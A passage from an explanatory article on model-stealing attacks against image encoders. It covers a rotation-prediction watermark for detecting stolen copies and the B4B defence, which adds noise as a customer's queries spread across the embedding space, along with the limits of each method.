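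They also built a watermark from rotation prediction. Besides the usual contrastive task, they trained the victim so that a small extra network could predict from the feature vector whether the image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. The owner keeps this network. To test a suspect encoder, the owner rotates some images, passes them through the suspect, and applies the small network to the resulting vectors. With an independently trained encoder, the network's predictions were correct about 50% of the time, which is chance.

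Stolen encoders did better than chance, and the margin grew with the number of queries. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.07 after 10,000 queries and 0.11 after 50,000, which seems to mean 7 and 11 percentage points. Both margins were far too large to be luck, since the probability of getting even the smaller one by chance was below one in a trillion. The trend suggests that the mark would be fainter below 4,000 queries, though the owner could again compensate with more test images.

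The method assumes that independently trained encoders do not contain the same information about rotation, and that the attacker cannot guess the secret task. Rotation is an odd choice because predicting it is a standard way to train encoders. An encoder trained independently on rotations might still avoid being flagged as stolen, because it would represent the information differently from the encoder the small network was trained on.

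### Charging for coverage

Dubiński and colleagues designed B4B to protect encoders during the attack. It relies on the observation that an honest customer usually has one task. When they plotted an ImageNet encoder's vectors for clothes, house numbers and two sets of everyday photographs, each dataset filled its own small region of the embedding space. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder has to query across many regions.

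The service measures this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that nearby vectors usually share a bucket and distant ones rarely do. It records the share $c$ of all buckets that a customer's vectors have reached, and adds random noise to each returned vector with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

The company chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the noise is about $\alpha$ when the customer has reached a share $\beta$ of the buckets. A small $\lambda$ keeps the noise low until then. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and, for illustration, $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise grows like this:

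| Share of buckets reached | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 5.0 |

An attacker could open several accounts and use each for one region. To make this harder, the service transforms each customer's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the numbers, padding them with constants or applying an affine map. A classifier trained on one customer's vectors works as before, but vectors from two accounts can't be combined directly. To undo an affine map exactly, the attacker would need to submit the same $d+1$ images from both accounts, where $d$ is the number of features. For 2,048 features, this means 2,049 duplicate queries for each extra account, and more if the vectors are noisy.

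Dubiński and colleagues report that the defence made stolen encoders worse, whether the attacker used one account or several, and barely affected honest customers' classifiers. But it may do little against an attacker who sends few queries, because each query can reach at most one new bucket. If a service used 4,096 buckets, 250 queries could reach at most about 6% of them. An attack like RDA, with 2,500 queries, could in principle reach 61%, enough for the noise to matter.

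An attacker who wants the encoder for only one kind of image can also keep their queries inside one region. B4B treats a user who sends only CIFAR-10 images as legitimate. In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, an ImageNet encoder gave 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A copy trained with a squared-distance loss on its outputs for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 75.7%. Their best copy trained on 250,000 varied ImageNet photographs gave 80.0%, only about four points more.
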